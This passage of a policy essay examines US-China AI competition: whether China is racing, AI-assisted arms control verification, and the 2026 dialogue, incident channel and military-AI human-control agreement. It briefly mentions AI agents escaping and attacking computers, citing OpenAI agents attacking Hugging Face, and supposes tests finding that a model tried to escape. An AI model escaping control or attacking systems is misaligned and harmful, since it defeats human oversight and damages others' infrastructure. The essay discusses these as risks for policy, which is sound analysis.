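Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might also help by monitoring arms control agreements and helping countries make binding commitments. An AI inspector could, for example, read all of a data centre's records and tell the other country only whether they showed a forbidden training run. That would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because no foreign official would see the records. But both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and a country that doubted its own AI was aligned would have good reason to doubt the inspector too.

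Katzke and Futerman think lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that nuclear verification can only be "a tool" for governments that already recognise the futility of an arms race.

### Is China racing?

The American case for racing depends heavily on the belief that China is already racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues rely on, concluded that this story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

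Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy or technology controls that were normal in the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China doesn't obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

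China's leaders talk more about spreading AI than about monopolising it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged countries to use open-source AI and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be focusing on using AI widely, while the United States puts more effort into building the most advanced models.

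Other evidence suggests that China is racing. It has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its companies have copied American models on a large scale and usually match them within months, and at least one DeepSeek researcher has described his work as part of an arms race. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A secret government project would also leave few traces in speeches.

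Most of this evidence fits a country that wants to catch up and profit from AI. As American companies have shown, a company can try to build AGI without its government ordering it to reach superintelligence first. Xi's support for open-source AI is weak evidence that he doesn't expect a single AI system to be decisive, since he would presumably want to keep such a system secret. But publishing models also makes commercial sense for a country that is behind, because it attracts users and makes the leader's products harder to sell.

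The public evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that China is certain to race, which is the claim that the case for an American race most depends on. The evidence also can't show that China would keep an agreement. Whether China races may depend on what the United States does, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

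Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. Trump has said repeatedly that whoever wins AI wins, and American companies have openly said they are trying to build AGI. An official in Beijing who wanted an agreement would have to persuade his colleagues despite these statements. At present, it may be harder for the United States to reassure China than the reverse.

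### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next exchange by November.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official announcements of their AI talks. The announcements are nearly identical except for the name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House's version and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in that of China's State Council. Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the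 talks are about machines far smarter than humans.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

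Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader statement, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

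The military agreement could reduce the danger of two automated systems starting a war before anyone understood what was happening, but it would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update might turn one into the other. The agreement also places no limit on AI training, and developers could lose control of an AI that had never been connected to a weapon.

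The incident channel may be more useful than it sounds. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help China stop the agents. The channel will be much less useful if companies don't tell officials about accidents, or if officials are too embarrassed to report them.

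Sharing test methods could also help governments agree on how dangerous AI is. Governments that disagree about this will have trouble agreeing to limit AI, and Abraham and colleagues stress that they need a common understanding of the risks. If American and Chinese researchers ran the same test and both found that a model tried to escape, each government would have less reason to suspect that the other's warning was a trick to slow it down.

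None of these measures limits how quickly either country can build more powerful AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation". According to the formulas above, a president who saw so little danger and expected to win the race would have little reason to give it up.

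The two countries are also still arguing about chips. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions make it harder for China to cheat on a future agreement, which might reassure Americans, but China sees them as an attempt to win the race. The United States could perhaps offer some chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that used them. China would then have a reason to accept monitoring, but it would also have more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

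Small agreements might build trust for larger ones. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that the United States and China begin with something easy, such as farm trade. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A ban on superintelligence would have to outlast both men's time in office, so it would need inspections that their successors could rely on.

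Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could agree to give each other advance notice of their countries' largest training runs. Each government could check the other's notices against satellite photographs of the other's data centres, without either admitting foreign inspectors. This would give both governments some practice at checking each other's claims before either had to rely on them for its survival, though the notices would not reveal what a model could do or slow its development.
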